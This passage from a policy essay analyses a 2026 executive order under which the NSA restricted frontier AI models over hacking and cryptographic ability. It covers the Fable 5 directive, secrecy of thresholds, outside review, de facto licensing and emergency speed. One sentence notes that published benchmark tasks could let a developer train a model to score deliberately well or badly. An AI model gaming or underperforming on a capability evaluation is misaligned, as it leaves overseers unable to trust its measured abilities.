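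Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). She reasoned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Evidence from hacking supports her, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones in that field. Replacing encryption across banks, governments and old equipment usually takes years, so if cryptographic ability spreads about as fast as hacking ability has, a pause by two American companies would stop being useful long before everyone had switched.

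A general pause would also have stopped helpful work. Three of Anthropic's four papers gave people more reason to trust the systems they examined, and nobody could have known the results beforehand. The NSA's reported concern is still legitimate, because each new attack that somebody writes down can be stolen. But the agency has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, and a weakness is useful for codebreaking only while others don't know about it. Restricted handling of dangerous results, with civilian cryptographers involved and research continuing, addresses the risk of theft and does much less harm than a pause.

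### Can the threshold stay secret?

Ropes & Gray's main worry about the executive order is that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a classified threshold. Developers also had no chance to comment on the threshold, though they usually can comment on a federal standard. A company that can't see the threshold can't easily plan a release around it or show that the NSA applied it wrongly.

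The government has a good reason for some secrecy. If it published the benchmark's tasks, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might also reveal which government defences officials consider weak. The order partly offsets this secrecy by letting developers ask for a verdict while a model is still under development, and by letting agencies share their assessments with developers where appropriate. These provisions help a large company with security-cleared staff more than a small open-weight developer, who can't withdraw a model after publishing it.

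The NSA could keep its test tasks classified while publishing the threshold as a description of the ability it is concerned about, including how well protected the targets are and how much human help the model gets. OpenAI's public definition of its Critical level does roughly this. The Atlantic Council recommends the same division, along with a public standard for distinguishing a flaw that a developer can patch from a national emergency.

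Publishing the definition would not show whether the NSA had measured a model correctly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they are better suited to catching technical errors than to resisting pressure from the department.

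The Atlantic Council would instead have CAISI lead the evaluations, because CAISI is a civilian standards body whose agreements are public. The reported change in who CAISI's staff answer to makes this option less attractive than it was in July, unless Congress protects the centre's independence. The Council also warns that companies may share less with evaluators if anything they disclose can lead to a shutdown. It therefore proposes thresholds for review that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

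### How voluntary was it?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No single step amounted to a licence, but after the government had taken one company's models offline, any request to another company carried an implied threat. OpenAI received its request two weeks after the Fable 5 directive.

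Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Leicht explains that companies went along with it because they feared what the administration would do if they refused, and some were also alarmed by their own models. He expects that officials will sometimes delay a release just by taking longer over the tests, and will often refuse developers who ask for permission.

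The word "voluntary" accurately describes the law but poorly describes the choice OpenAI faced in June. Conner's term, however, can suggest a more settled system than the one that existed. A licensing system has an application, a standard and a decision that the applicant can appeal. In the summer of 2026, developers had to ask permission without any of those protections, which is arguably worse for them than a well-designed licence.

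Unclear rules also leave room for favouritism. Conner imagines officials treating the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what its models may output. These are predictions, but there were reasons to worry. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to foreign adversaries, and the two were still in litigation.

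The events of June don't clearly show whether the government favoured some companies over others. Officials restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, though OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract and was not in a legal fight with the government. That counts against simple favouritism. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a binding directive after its launch, and the public can't tell whether the difference reflected the models, Anthropic's conduct in the talks or its bad relations with the administration. The public could tell if the government published its criteria and gave its reasons in writing.

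### What speed was worth

The administration's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Congress usually takes at least several months to pass a law, and by November anyone could download a model with Mythos-class hacking ability. If the government had waited for legislation, it would have missed the whole period in which limits on the leading American models could help. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. The limits on public access also lasted less than three weeks each.

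Short limits cause little disruption, but they help only if defenders use the time. The Fable 5 directive mostly didn't help, because it took the better model away from defenders for longer than it gave them a lead. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 was better designed because it let selected partners use the model while the public waited. But that wait lasted only twelve days, which left very little time for repairs, since a maintainer needs two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw.

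Congress could let the executive branch keep acting quickly while adding some protection. The Atlantic Council proposes that the executive branch should have to write down its evidence of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. That limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was offline for only 19 days. The written finding probably would have made a difference, because officials would have had to explain why a capability that Anthropic said was available elsewhere justified shutting down one company's models.
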